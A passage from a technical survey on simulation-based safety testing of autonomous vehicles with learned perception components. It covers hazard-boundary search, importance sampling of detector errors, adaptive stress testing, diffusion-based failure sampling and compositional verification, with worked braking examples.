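The last two rows of the table are less impressive than they look, because a pair can qualify with no violation in its neighbourhood. It needs only 13 safe runs there at a closeness of 0.15, and ten at 0.20. Some of the 315.4 solutions may therefore lie deep inside a safe region, as may some of those found by the other two methods. The row for 0.10 is the fairest summary of the experiment, because 0.10 is the loosest tested threshold that requires at least one violation nearby.

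Random search may have reached the boundary more often than its score of 0.5 in that row indicates. It scatters its pairs over 29 dimensions, so probably very few of them have 35 neighbours. A pair on the boundary can fail to count because the interval around it is too wide. MLCSHE gets crowded neighbourhoods more easily because it runs the same scenario with several behaviours, and two such pairs already agree on all seven scenario settings. Part of its advantage may come from this crowding rather than from being better at finding the boundary.

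The Wilson interval also assumes that the runs in a neighbourhood are independent random draws from it, but the search selected them and kept breeding from pairs that scored well. Sampling the same neighbourhood uniformly could give a different share of violations. A tester could check this with fresh random runs around some of the reported pairs. At five minutes per simulation, 100 runs around each of 20 pairs would take one computer about a week.

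The genetic algorithm was also at a disadvantage. It used standard settings from the literature, including a mutation rate of 0.01, while Sharifi and colleagues tuned MLCSHE on two benchmark problems and gave it a mutation rate of 1. They point out that more mutation would make the genetic algorithm resemble random search, and their preliminary tests confirmed this. But MLCSHE also gets variety from a rule that archived members must differ by at least 0.4, and the genetic algorithm has no equivalent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of two populations from the effect of that rule, but adding a similar rule to the genetic algorithm would.

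All three methods vary scenario and behaviour together, so the experiment compares ways of searching the joint space but does not measure the benefit of searching it rather than scenarios alone. Measuring that would require another 1,300 runs that vary only the scenario and use Pylot's own detector. Amini and colleagues found 19 violations in 1,000 single runs of Pylot, which corresponds to about 25 in 1,300. This is only a rough guide, because their scenarios were different and a count of violations is not comparable with a count of boundary solutions. A fair comparison would count the distinct scenarios in which each approach finds a violation that the real detector could cause.

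### Weather without a camera

Two of the seven scenario settings in *Safer Learning-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Sharifi, 2024), weather and time of day, may have had little or no effect. Weather has seven options, from clear to hard rain, and time of day has three. Rain and darkness normally affect a driving system by making objects harder to see. In this experiment the search sets the detector's output, so a dark, wet image can't cause a missed vehicle.

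Weather could still influence a run if another module, such as a traffic-light detector, uses the camera images, or if the simulator makes wet roads slippery. The tester can check by changing only the weather and the time of day in a pair and comparing the car's path. Several repeats are necessary because CARLA itself varies between runs.

If these settings have no effect, they distort the counts. At most nine of the 29 settings are categorical: the seven for the scenario and the two object labels. Two pairs that differ only in weather and time of day are therefore at least ½ × 2/9 ≈ 0.11 apart, which is above the distinctness threshold of 0.1. The same dangerous situation could count three times if it appears at noon, sunset and night, with different weather each time.

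The distortion applies to all three methods and matters less at higher distinctness thresholds, where MLCSHE still found the most solutions. At a closeness of 0.10 and a distinctness threshold of 0.2, MLCSHE found 57.5 solutions and the genetic algorithm found 18.8. When the distinctness threshold was 0.3, they found 17.9 and 8.0. Random search found at most 0.5 at either threshold.

### Outputs that no detector would produce

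The behaviours in the search are freely written output sequences and may not be realistic, so some pairs of scenario and behaviour in the map may be impossible for any real detector.

Sharifi and colleagues reply that it is hard to know in advance which behaviours are impossible, and that the impossible ones do no harm because a car will never enter that part of the space while driving, so a monitor based on the map will never react to it. They add that the violations are real in the sense that the full system was running in the simulator when the car came too close to the other vehicle.

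The reply works best for a monitor that looks up the exact pair it observes. It is weaker for a monitor that relies on the estimated boundary, because the estimates mix possible and impossible pairs. Suppose a realistic pair has 40 neighbours. Twenty are realistic and safe, and the other 20 are impossible and include 4 violations. The pair's estimated share of violations is 10%, so it seems to lie on the boundary, and the monitor would trigger a fallback even though all the realistic neighbours are safe.

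Impossible pairs also use up simulations. If half of the 1,300 runs tested impossible outputs, they would have taken more than two days of computing time. A crash caused by an impossible output is also of little use to a developer who wants to fix the car. Drawing the behaviour population from a perception error model would avoid many of these cases, but would also reduce coverage.

The results are also hard to interpret. MLCSHE returns a list of pairs without explaining why the system tolerates a false detection in one scenario but not in another. Sharifi and colleagues accept this because explaining it would require tracing how the rest of the system uses the learned component's outputs in each scenario. Testers therefore have to spot implausible pairs manually.

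### DeepJanus: two similar roads, two outcomes

An older way to find a boundary keeps the learned component fixed. Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, present DeepJanus, a tool that searches for pairs of nearly identical inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it doesn't. They call the set of these pairs the frontier of behaviours.

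In the DeepJanus driving experiment, the inputs were roads and the system was a car that a neural network steered from camera images. DeepJanus starts with a road on which the car stays in its lane and makes a copy with a slightly different shape. It simulates the car on both roads and measures the safety margin on each, which is half the lane width minus the car's largest distance from the lane's centre. A negative margin means the car left the lane.

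The search has two goals. One is to make the product of the two margins small; for example, margins of 0.4 m and 0.1 m give a product of 0.04. If the second margin is negative, the twins lie on opposite sides of the frontier and get a fixed score of −1, the best possible. The other goal is to keep the twins similar to each other but different from those already in the archive, so that the results spread along the whole frontier.

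Riccio and Tonella compared two versions of the steering network. They trained the weaker one on a single type of winding road and the stronger one on 30 additional types. To check whether the roads on which the car failed were realistic, they used American design guidelines, which require a curve radius of at least 47 feet (14 m) at the car's speed. With the weaker network, 56 of 229 such roads met this minimum, but with the stronger one only 1 of 142 did, by less than half a foot.

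This check gives a rule for separating realistic failures from irrelevant ones for scenarios, and MLCSHE has no such rule for behaviours. Road design guidelines describe what a proper curve looks like, but no comparable guideline exists for the mistakes of an obstacle detector.

Sharifi and colleagues give two reasons why DeepJanus does not solve their problem. The first is that a component's effect on safety shows only when the whole system runs in its environment. This applies to DeepJanus's experiment on handwritten digits, but not really to its driving experiment, where the network steers a simulated car in a closed loop. The second, stronger reason is that a safe and an unsafe input can lie side by side in a region where almost everything is safe, so finding such a pair does not show that the risk is high nearby.

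### CoCoMEGA: co-evolution with the real network

*Using Cooperative Co-evolutionary Search to Generate Metamorphic Test Cases* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2024) applies co-evolution to scenarios and changes to scenarios, rather than to scenarios and component behaviour. Its tool, CoCoMEGA, comes partly from the research group behind MLCSHE and shares much of MLCSHE's structure, including the two populations, the archives and the rule that each member gets the score of its best pair.

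CoCoMEGA uses metamorphic testing, which compares two runs instead of judging one. The tester may not know the right speed for a foggy street, but can require the car to drive more slowly there than on the same street in clear weather. The search uses two populations, one of original scenarios and one of sequences of changes to them. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing* (2025), which builds on CoCoMEGA, describes changes such as adding a pedestrian, changing the weather and adjusting a vehicle's speed.

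The score measures how far the car falls short of the requirement. If the car drives at 10 m/s in clear weather and must slow by 20% in fog, its limit in fog is 8 m/s. At 9 m/s, it breaks the rule by 1 m/s. The program first aligns the two runs in time, because the car may reach the same situation a little earlier in one of them. It then averages the shortfall over the period in which the rule should apply. Averaging can hide a short violation. For example, a car that drives at 9 m/s for a quarter of that period and 6 m/s for the rest gets a score of −1.25 and passes.

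In tests on InterFuser in CARLA, CoCoMEGA found more severe and more varied rule violations than the baseline methods. Experts who reviewed the violations judged that most represented real safety risks. Their review usefully supplements the simulation results, because dangerous behaviour such as driving too fast in fog may not cause a crash during the test.

The three tools vary different things, and this determines how long their results last.

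| Tool | What one test combines | Learned component | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | Two similar inputs | The real network responds | The tester searches again |
| CoCoMEGA | A scenario and a change to it | The real network responds | The tester searches again |
| MLCSHE | A scenario and a sequence of detector outputs | The search imposes the outputs | The map still applies if the rest of the car is unchanged |

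In CoCoMEGA, both parts of each pair describe the scenario. Yousefizadeh and colleagues therefore get only behaviours that InterFuser actually produces in the simulator, which avoids impossible outputs. But they cannot test what would happen if the network detected a pedestrian half a second later than it does now.

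## Estimating how probable violations are over scenarios and behaviours

A map of the hazard boundary does not show how often each pair of scenario and behaviour would occur when a car is driving. To estimate how probable a violation is, the tester needs a probability for every pair. If violations are rare, the tester also needs importance sampling, which works for pairs as it does for scenarios.

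### The weight of a pair

A run starts with a scenario u drawn from p(u). At each time step t, the component produces an output bₜ with a probability that depends on the current state sₜ, such as the distance to the obstacle. The simulator then computes the next state. If nothing else is random, the probability of the whole pair is

p(u, b) = p(u) × p(b₁ | s₁) × p(b₂ | s₂) × … × p(b_T | s_T).

The state must include everything that affects the next output. For example, if misses cluster in time, the state must include whether the detector missed the obstacle one step earlier.

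The tester now replaces p(u) with a proposal q(u), and each p(bₜ | sₜ) with a proposal q(bₜ | sₜ). Dividing the real probability of the pair by its probability under the proposals gives the weight:

w(u, b) = [p(u)/q(u)] × ∏ₜ [p(bₜ | sₜ)/q(bₜ | sₜ)].

The estimate of μ is the average of V(u, b) × w(u, b) over all runs. Random elements whose distribution the tester does not change, such as CARLA's pedestrians, have the same probability in the numerator and denominator of w(u, b), so they cancel. If the tester does not change the distribution of the component's behaviour, the component's factor in w(u, b) equals 1 and only the scenario weight remains.

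### Both parts in the braking example

In the braking example, the delay d stands for the whole output sequence, so the product has one factor. The real distance g is uniform between 30 and 80 m, and the real delay is exponential with a mean of 0.2 s. Suppose the tester draws g uniformly between 30 and 50 m, and d from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 s. The weight is

w(g, d) = [(1/50)/(1/20)] × [5e^(−5d)/e^(−d)] = 2e^(−4d).

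In a run with g = 35 m and d = 0.6 s, the car needs 12 + 25 = 37 m to stop, so it crashes. The run counts as 2e^(−2.4) ≈ 0.18 of a crash.

About 49% of runs now end in a crash, up from 2.3%. The variance per run falls from 0.0224 to 0.0047, which reduces the number of runs needed by a factor of 4.8. The best choice of distances alone would reduce it by a factor of only 3.3.

The proposal has a flaw, however, because it never places an obstacle beyond 50 m. Crashes there have a probability of

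(4/50) × (e^(−6.25) − e^(−13.75)) ≈ 0.00015,

or 0.7% of the total crash probability. The estimate therefore settles at 2.28% instead of 2.29%, however many runs the tester adds.

That error is harmless here, but it can't be detected from the runs, and it could be much larger. If the detector missed the obstacle completely in one run out of a hundred, crashes beyond 50 m would make up 19% of all crashes, and an estimate from the same proposal would omit all of them. A simple remedy is to draw a tenth of the runs from the real distributions. No weight can then exceed 10, and the estimate is correct on average. In the original example, this raises the variance by about 40%.

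### Why weights become unstable in long runs

A weight that is the product of a hundred ratios behaves much worse than a product of two. Suppose a run has 100 detector outputs, each with an independent 1% chance of missing the obstacle. If the car crashes only when the last ten outputs are all misses, the probability of a crash is 0.01¹⁰ = 10⁻²⁰.

Suppose the tester raises the chance of a miss to 50% throughout the run. Crashes become much more frequent, at one run in 1,024, but almost all of them are unrealistic. Each of the first 90 outputs multiplies the run's weight by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98 if the detector finds the obstacle and by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 if it does not, so each harmless miss leaves the weight 99 times smaller than a detection would. A typical crash under this proposal contains about 45 harmless misses, while a typical real crash contains about one. Crashes with so few harmless misses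 account for almost all of the real crash probability, and the proposal practically never produces them.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed how many runs a proposal needs. The number is roughly e^D, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the proposal is from the distribution of real failures. To compute it, take a real failure, divide its probability among real failures by its probability under the proposal, and average the logarithm of this ratio over all real failures. When the outputs are independent, D is a sum over time steps, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the length of the run. For the 50% proposal,

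D = 90 × (0.99 ln 1.98 + 0.01 ln 0.02) + 10 × ln 2 ≈ 64.3,

and e^64.3 is about 10²⁸.

| Chance of a miss in the proposal | Runs that crash | Runs needed (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% throughout, as in reality | 1 in 10²⁰ | 10²⁰ |
| 50% throughout | 1 in 1,024 | 10²⁸ |
| 1% at first, 50% for the last ten outputs | 1 in 1,024 | 10³ |

The 50% proposal is far worse than no importance sampling. Adding extra misses only when they matter makes the estimation easy, even though the share of crashes is the same.

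Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) turned this rule into an exact condition in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*. The estimate becomes reliable if and only if the number of runs is far larger than the ratio above for practically every real failure. In the braking example, the ratio is infinite for crashes beyond 50 m but at most 32 for crashes within 50 m, for which a few thousand runs are plenty.

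Testers often judge an estimate by how much the weighted results vary within the sample. Chatterjee and Diaconis warn against relying on this, because an estimate can look precise even when the sample has missed the important runs.

### The ideal proposal at each step

The best proposal depends on how dangerous the current state already is. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition*, write v(s) for the probability that a run now in state s ends in a failure. If output b leads to state s′, the ideal proposal is

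q*(b | s) = p(b | s) × v(s′)/v(s).

Suppose the chance of a miss is 1%, and the car crashes with probability 0.3 after a miss and 0.001 after a detection. Then v(s) = 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.004, and the ideal proposal draws a miss 75% of the time. The ideal proposal leaves the miss rate almost unchanged far from the obstacle, where one miss barely changes the crash probability.

This choice also removes the instability. Each step multiplies the weight by v(s)/v(s′), so the intermediate values cancel. Only v(s₁) remains, because v is 1 once the car has crashed. To extend the result to pairs, the tester draws u in proportion to p(u) × v(s₁). Every run then ends in a violation and has the same weight, μ.

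In the braking example, the tester would draw the distance g from a density proportional to e^(−(g − 25)/4), then set the delay d to the crash limit (g − 25)/20 plus an exponentially distributed amount with a mean of 0.2 s. Each run would crash and count as 0.0229 of a crash. This proposal makes the distribution of the delay depend on the distance, which the simpler proposal above did not.

In practice nobody knows v, so Corso and his co-authors computed it by working backwards from crashes on a grid of positions and speeds. This is feasible for two vehicles, and to handle five they combined the results for pairs. Their disturbances cover only the environment, with other drivers braking, accelerating or changing their turn signals unexpectedly. The method also requires the tester to know how states follow one another and to be able to start the simulator in any state, which is not possible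 with a complex simulator such as CARLA.

### A braking test with a fitted error model

A tester can instead learn an approximate proposal from ordinary simulation runs. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling of Perception Error* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) does this for a car with a learned obstacle detector. In its CARLA test, the car follows another vehicle for 100 steps of 0.05 s. Both start at 70 km/h, 15 m apart. The front vehicle then brakes abruptly, and the car applies its emergency brakes if the detector reports an obstacle within 10 m. A run counts as a crash if the front vehicle comes within 2 m of the car's camera.

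The detector was YOLO, a neural network that finds objects in an image in a single pass. Innes and Ramamoorthy trained it on KITTI, a collection of real traffic photographs. Because CARLA's images look different from photographs, they replaced the detector with a perception error model, which they fitted to the detector's results on 37,498 labelled obstacles. The model is a small neural network that predicts the chance of detection from the obstacle's type, position, orientation and how much of it is hidden. Given one detected and one missed obstacle from data not used for fitting, the model gave the detected one the higher chance 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

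The proposal is a second neural network, whose only input is the distance between the vehicles. It starts as an imitation of the error model and improves in ten stages:

1. The program simulates 100 runs with the current proposal.
2. It ranks them by how close they came to a crash and keeps the most dangerous ones.
3. It trains the proposal to make the detector outputs in those runs more likely.

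Early on, the kept runs are only near misses, but the standard tightens until they are crashes. A final 100 runs give the estimate.

Each kept run should count in the training according to its importance weight. But each weight is a product over 100 steps, and the weights can differ so much that one run outweighs all the others and stalls the learning. Innes and Ramamoorthy therefore raise every weight to the power of 0.1, which reduces a ratio of 10³⁰ between two weights to 10³. They train the proposal with these smoothed weights but compute the final estimate with the full weights, so the smoothing does not bias the estimate.

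They compared the result with ordinary sampling and with a flat proposal, under which the obstacle is detected half the time at any distance. The estimates in the last three rows are averages over ten repetitions.

| Method | Runs that crashed | Estimated crash probability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0 of 10,000 | 0 | – |
| Flat 50% detection | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
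| Flat 50% detection | 748 of 1,000 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Adaptive proposal | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The flat proposal produced crashes more often, but its estimate was useless for the same reason as in the example with 100 outputs. It added misses throughout the run, many of which did not contribute to the crash. Under the error model, its typical crash was about 10⁶⁹ times less likely than a typical crash from the adaptive proposal. Using ten times as many runs raised the flat estimate 18,000-fold, but if the adaptive estimate is about right, the flat estimate was still 29 orders of magnitude too low.

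The standard errors would have misled a tester, because the flat proposal's estimate was worse but looked more precise. With 100 runs, its standard error was 18% of the estimate, compared with 76% for the adaptive proposal.

The adaptive proposal came to resemble the ideal one. At harmless distances, it detected the obstacle 98% to 99.9% of the time, as the error model does, and it lowered the rate as the vehicles approached distances where a miss would cause a crash. Nobody can check the estimate by ordinary sampling, which would take far more than 10¹⁴ runs. When Innes and Ramamoorthy ranked runs by other measures of safety, their estimates were 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ and 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, so at least the order of magnitude is stable.

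### How much the error model decides

An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ means one crash in 200 trillion such manoeuvres. This is the probability under the error model, and it applies to the real detector only if that model is right. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that the model is well calibrated but point out that it produces no false detections and ignores weather, time of day and reflections from the road.

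The error model's lack of memory probably matters more. Given the distance and the other inputs, the model draws each output independently. Under this model, the typical crash from the adaptive proposal had a probability of about e^(−41.6), roughly that of nine independent misses with a 1% chance each. If misses clustered as in the earlier pedestrian example, nine in a row would have a probability of about 0.4% instead of 10⁻¹⁸. The real crash probability could therefore be many orders of magnitude higher. The same method would work for a model with memory if the state recorded the previous output.

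The scenario u was also fixed, with the vehicles starting at the same speeds and distance in every run, and only the detector's outputs were random. The scenario factor p(u)/q(u) was therefore 1, and the estimate is the crash probability for that scenario alone. Estimating the crash probability in real traffic would require a distribution over gaps, speeds and braking manoeuvres, and a proposal for the detector that takes these into account. A few scenarios with very short gaps could easily contribute more to the total than all the others combined.

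### Adaptive stress testing

Some methods use the probabilities of disturbances to find failures but do not estimate how probable failure is overall. Adaptive stress testing, for example, searches for the most likely path to a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) applies it to an aircraft collision avoidance system. An agent trained by reinforcement learning chooses the disturbances at each time step. It loses points for improbable choices and many more if the run ends safely, so it learns to cause a failure with the most probable disturbances it can. A second version looks for failures that occur in one system but not in another, which would suit comparing a car before and after retraining.

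*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The agent disturbed both the environment and the sensors by choosing each pedestrian's acceleration in two directions and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. A simple rule-based program drove the car, and the errors were random noise from an assumed distribution, not errors made by a learned detector.

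The most likely crashes contained almost no sensor noise, because the pedestrian's movements were enough to cause them. Koren and colleagues blamed the pedestrian in two of the three set-ups. In the third, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. Searching over pedestrian movements and sensor noise together can therefore find a failure that teaches testers nothing about perception, if the environment can cause a crash more easily. A tester who cares about perception could count only crashes for which the car is responsible.

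The original version of adaptive stress testing needed a new search for every starting position. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, trained one agent for a range of starts, with the car 26 to 44 m from the crossing at 30 to 50 km/h. The search covers the start of the scenario, the pedestrian's movements and the sensor noise. But they drew the starts uniformly and gave no reward for common ones, so the search does not use a real p(u).

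### Sampling many failures with a diffusion model

*Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to sample many failures, rather than find just one, in the proportions in which they would really occur. The method uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. Image generators work the same way, but here each sample is a complete sequence of disturbances.

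The model starts by imitating the assumed distribution of disturbances. The program then uses it to generate disturbance sequences intended to bring the system closer to failure, simulates them, and retrains the model on those that did. As the sequences become more dangerous, the program sets a target closer to failure, until enough of them end in failure.

On a simulated lunar lander, failures were so rare (about one in two million runs) that collecting 1,000 by ordinary sampling took the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The trained diffusion model generated runs of which 67% failed. These covered 88% of the real failures, meaning that each of those had a generated failure close to it. Adaptive stress testing produced failures in 91% of its runs but covered only 3% of the real ones. On an F-16 autopilot that prevents collisions with the ground, the diffusion model covered 98%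 of the failures and adaptive stress testing covered 0.2%.

Delecki and colleagues did not disturb both the environment and the sensors in any of their tests of physical systems. The pendulum test applied random forces, while the lander, the F-16 and a car at an intersection received noisy observations. The method also produces a sample of failures rather than their probability. Estimating that probability by importance sampling would require knowing how likely the diffusion model is to generate each sequence, and they did not compute such an estimate.

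Their method also assumes a fixed start. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) removed this limit for the intersection by giving the model the starting positions and speeds as input. The tested car always came from the south. The other vehicle's start, route and driving style varied at random, but the model generated only sensor noise.

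| Other vehicle comes from | Crashes per million ordinary runs | Runs that crash with generated noise | Real failures covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 80% |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 43% |
| East | 92 | 1.6% | 78% |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 90% |

The diffusion model made crashes about 150,000 times more frequent when the other vehicle came from the south, but only six times more frequent when it came from the north. One likely reason is that the program still drew the traffic at random. If two vehicles start so that they never come near each other, sensor noise can rarely make them collide. Also choosing dangerous starting conditions should waste fewer runs. Wang and colleagues set the noise level high enough to get a reasonable number of failures, so the crash rates do not show how often crashes would happen with a real sensor.

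Both methods work on commercial software too. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested the planner of an autonomous truck while another vehicle cut in ahead of it. The only disturbances were errors in the perceived position of that vehicle. Ordinary sampling found no crashes in 2,000 runs. The truck crashed in 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing and in 3.1% with diffusion-based sampling, but the crashes from diffusion-based sampling were far more probable under the noise model. Of the nine crashes found by diffusion-based sampling, four could not have been avoided by braking and five were the planner's fault.

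Warner and colleagues treated the noise as the largest error that a specification would allow, rather than fitting it to a real sensor. They argue that a sensor that meets the specification should be at least as safe. This avoids having to measure sensors, but a limit on the size of each error does not cover errors that persist. The study reports no overall failure probability.

### Sampling both with probabilities

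One existing experiment estimates a failure probability by sampling the environment and perception errors together. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* introduces SPAIS, a method that trains a neural network to propose disturbances for each state, and tests it on a pedestrian-crossing scenario. The disturbances in this test are the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the position and speed that the car perceives. The importance weight is the product over time steps from the formula above, and every factor includes both kinds of disturbance.

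Ten million runs with ordinary sampling gave a reference crash probability of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵. With 50,000 runs, the SPAIS estimate was off by 9% on average, compared with 28% for ordinary sampling and 22% for a simpler method that used the same proposal distribution in every state.

In another of its tests, a pendulum could fall to the left or to the right, but the simpler method learned an incomplete proposal that pushed it only one way. As a result, the method's estimates were 54% too low on average. They barely varied between repetitions, so repeating the test would not have exposed the error.

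SPAIS lacks two parts of a full joint estimate. It samples starting states from their ordinary distribution without favouring dangerous ones, and it draws perception errors from an assumed distribution rather than from a model fitted to a trained detector.

| Method and test | Disturbances in the environment | Disturbances in perception | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive proposal, braking in CARLA | None | Outputs from a fitted error model | Probability |
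| Adaptive stress testing, pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian's movements | Assumed noise | Most likely failure |
| Diffusion-based sampling, intersection (2025) | Random, but not made more dangerous | Assumed noise | Sample of failures |
| Both methods, commercial truck | None | Noise from a specification | Sets of failures |
| SPAIS, pedestrian crossing | Pedestrian's movements | Assumed noise | Probability |

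No study published by November 2026 appears to combine a realistic distribution over scenarios, an error model fitted to a real component, and proposal distributions that make dangerous values of both more frequent. Related work covers parts of the problem. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) changes only the distribution of starting conditions. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) combines random hazards with failures of perception and of the driving policy, but solves a simplified mathematical model instead of sampling runs of a driving system.

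The formula for the weight needs only one more factor to account for the scenario. It is harder to measure how scenarios and perception errors vary together, and to find a proposal distribution that covers every important kind of crash. Testers could begin with violations that are common enough to check by ordinary sampling, as in the SPAIS experiment, before applying the method to probabilities that nobody can check directly.

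## Analysing the system and the component separately

Instead of sampling scenarios and component behaviour together, testers can split the work into two steps. They first analyse the whole system with a simple stand-in for the learned component, to find the scenarios in which the component's behaviour could determine whether a run is safe or ends in a violation. They then examine the real component only in those scenarios. Each step is smaller than the joint problem, and some versions give a mathematical guarantee, but the approach requires an assumption about how the component can behave.

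### Compositional falsification

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia (2017), in *Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components*, developed this approach for systems that contain a learned classifier. It has four steps:

1. The tester simulates the system with a perfect classifier and records which scenarios end safely. The others end in a violation even with perfect perception, so the classifier isn't to blame for them.
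2. The tester repeats the simulation with a classifier that is always wrong.
3. The scenarios that are safe in step 1 but unsafe in step 2 form the region of uncertainty. The tester searches this region for inputs that the real classifier gets wrong, without running the rest of the system.
4. The tester runs the full system with the real classifier on those inputs. If the errors turn out to be harmless, the tester updates the region and searches again.

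The first two steps are cheap because the stand-ins need no images.

The main example is an emergency braking system in a car approaching a stationary car. The scenario consists of the initial speed (0 to 40 mph) and the initial distance (0 to 60 m). Radar measures distances up to 30 m. Beyond that, the system relies on a camera and AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to warn of an obstacle. AlexNet's errors can therefore matter only beyond 30 m, and only at some speeds.

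Dreossi and colleagues searched for errors by generating pictures of a car on a desert road and varying its sideways position, its distance and the brightness. AlexNet tended to miss cars in the middle of the road. They then ran the full system with misclassified pictures from the region of uncertainty. The last column of the table gives the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run, and a negative value means the simulated car continued past the obstacle.

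| Initial speed | Initial distance | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 40 m | −24.60 m |
| 27 mph | 45 m | −23.86 m |
| 31 mph | 56 m | −24.38 m |
| 24 mph | 35 m | 7.40 m |
| 25 mph | 45 m | 7.67 m |
| 28 mph | 50 m | 9.93 m |

Half of these errors caused a crash, but it would have been impossible to tell which from the pictures alone. In the 27 mph case, Dreossi and colleagues also moved the obstacle to the side of the picture, where AlexNet recognised it. The car then stopped with 9.09 m to spare, so the misclassification had caused the original crash. Another network, Inception-v3, failed to recognise a car 4.88 m away, but this made no difference because the system uses radar at that distance.

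Dreossi and colleagues do not expect the method to prove a complex system safe, and their search covered only three properties of one road scene. They suggest that the same steps could produce a proof if a verification tool covered the whole region of uncertainty.

The method can also miss violations because a component that is always wrong isn't necessarily the most dangerous one. Suppose a car wants to cross a junction ahead of an approaching lorry. If the detector reports the lorry at once, the car waits. If it never reports the lorry, the car gets across in time. But if it first reports the lorry when the car is halfway across, the car brakes in the lorry's path. The car is safe when the detector is always right and when it is always wrong, so the method doesn't include the scenario in the region of uncertainty.

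### The region in the braking example

In the braking example, a perfect detector has no delay and the car stops within 25 m, so every distance from 30 to 80 m is safe. If the delay never exceeds 1 s, the car needs at most 20 + 25 = 45 m to stop. Then only the 30% of scenarios in which the obstacle appears between 30 and 45 m need component tests.

Without a limit on the delay, the worst detector never reports the obstacle and the car crashes at every distance. The region of uncertainty then covers the full range from 30 to 80 m.

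The exponential distribution in the example has no upper limit, and 0.67% of its delays exceed 1 s. Joint sampling doesn't need a limit, whereas a tester who assumed a limit of 1 s would miss the crashes beyond 45 m, which make up e^(−3.75) ≈ 2.4% of all crashes.

### Probabilistic abstractions of perception

A tester who knows how often the component errs can use a less pessimistic stand-in for it. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) build one from labelled images, much as testers fit a perception error model. They divide the system's possible states into a small number of cells, which lets them calculate the failure probability directly instead of sampling runs.

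For each lighting condition e and cell s, they count how often the network gives each output y:

α(y | s, e) = (images from s and e with output y) / (all images from s and e).

The controller's rules and the system's motion determine which cell the system enters after each output. Adding the probabilities of all outputs that lead from s to s′ gives the probability of that transition. These transition probabilities form a matrix P, and P^H gives the probability of being in each cell after H steps, for each starting cell.

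Watson and colleagues applied this to TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a taxiway from camera images. They divided sideways position into five ranges and heading into three. A run failed if the aircraft strayed more than 8 m from the centreline or turned more than 35 degrees away from it. The table gives the highest failure probability over 40 steps when the aircraft starts in the central position and heading ranges at least 90% of the time.

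| Lighting in steps 1–20 | Lighting in steps 21–40 | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Bright | Bright | 3.0% |
| Bright | Dark | 32.3% |
| Dark | Bright | 36.8% |
| Dark | Dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled images | Pooled images | 30.7% |

A single model fitted to all the images would overestimate the risk in bright light tenfold and underestimate the risk in the dark by almost half.

If the order of the lighting conditions is unknown, Watson and colleagues use a general bound. Suppose each 20-step segment fails with probability at most ε from any allowed starting distribution, and a segment that does not fail ends in another allowed distribution. Then k segments fail with probability at most

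1 − (1 − ε)^k.

They proved this with ε = 0.306 for any mixture of bright and dark segments. After ten segments the bound is 97.4%, which is correct but gives the tester almost no information.

The calculation assumes that the network's errors depend only on the lighting and the current cell, so it ignores errors that persist from one image to the next, such as those caused by a shadow on the taxiway.

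### Allowing for limited data and new conditions

The error probabilities in such a model are estimates from a limited number of images. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces each probability with a confidence interval. Verification software then calculates the lowest probability of success that any values within the intervals could produce. The result is a guarantee, at a stated level of confidence in the data, that at least this share of runs will succeed.

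The tests used a simulated vehicle that heads for a target whose position it can only estimate. In one comparison, the guaranteed success rate was 58%, although all 1,000 runs in each of four test sets succeeded. In another, dividing the space into cells 0.5 units wide instead of 1.0 raised the guarantee from 3.6% to 99.98%. A low guarantee can therefore be due more to a coarse model than to a dangerous vehicle.

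The method also checks whether the model still applies in a new environment. Peper and colleagues collect new data there, estimate the error probabilities again and calculate the chance that the new estimates lie within the old intervals. The median chance across all cells was 65% to 78% when the environment had not changed, and zero in ten environments with a strong bias in the position estimates. They excluded smaller biases because they could not be certain whether the old model still applied. A median also gives little information about the worst-fitting cells, which may be the ones where the vehicle crashes.

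### Reachability under bounded errors

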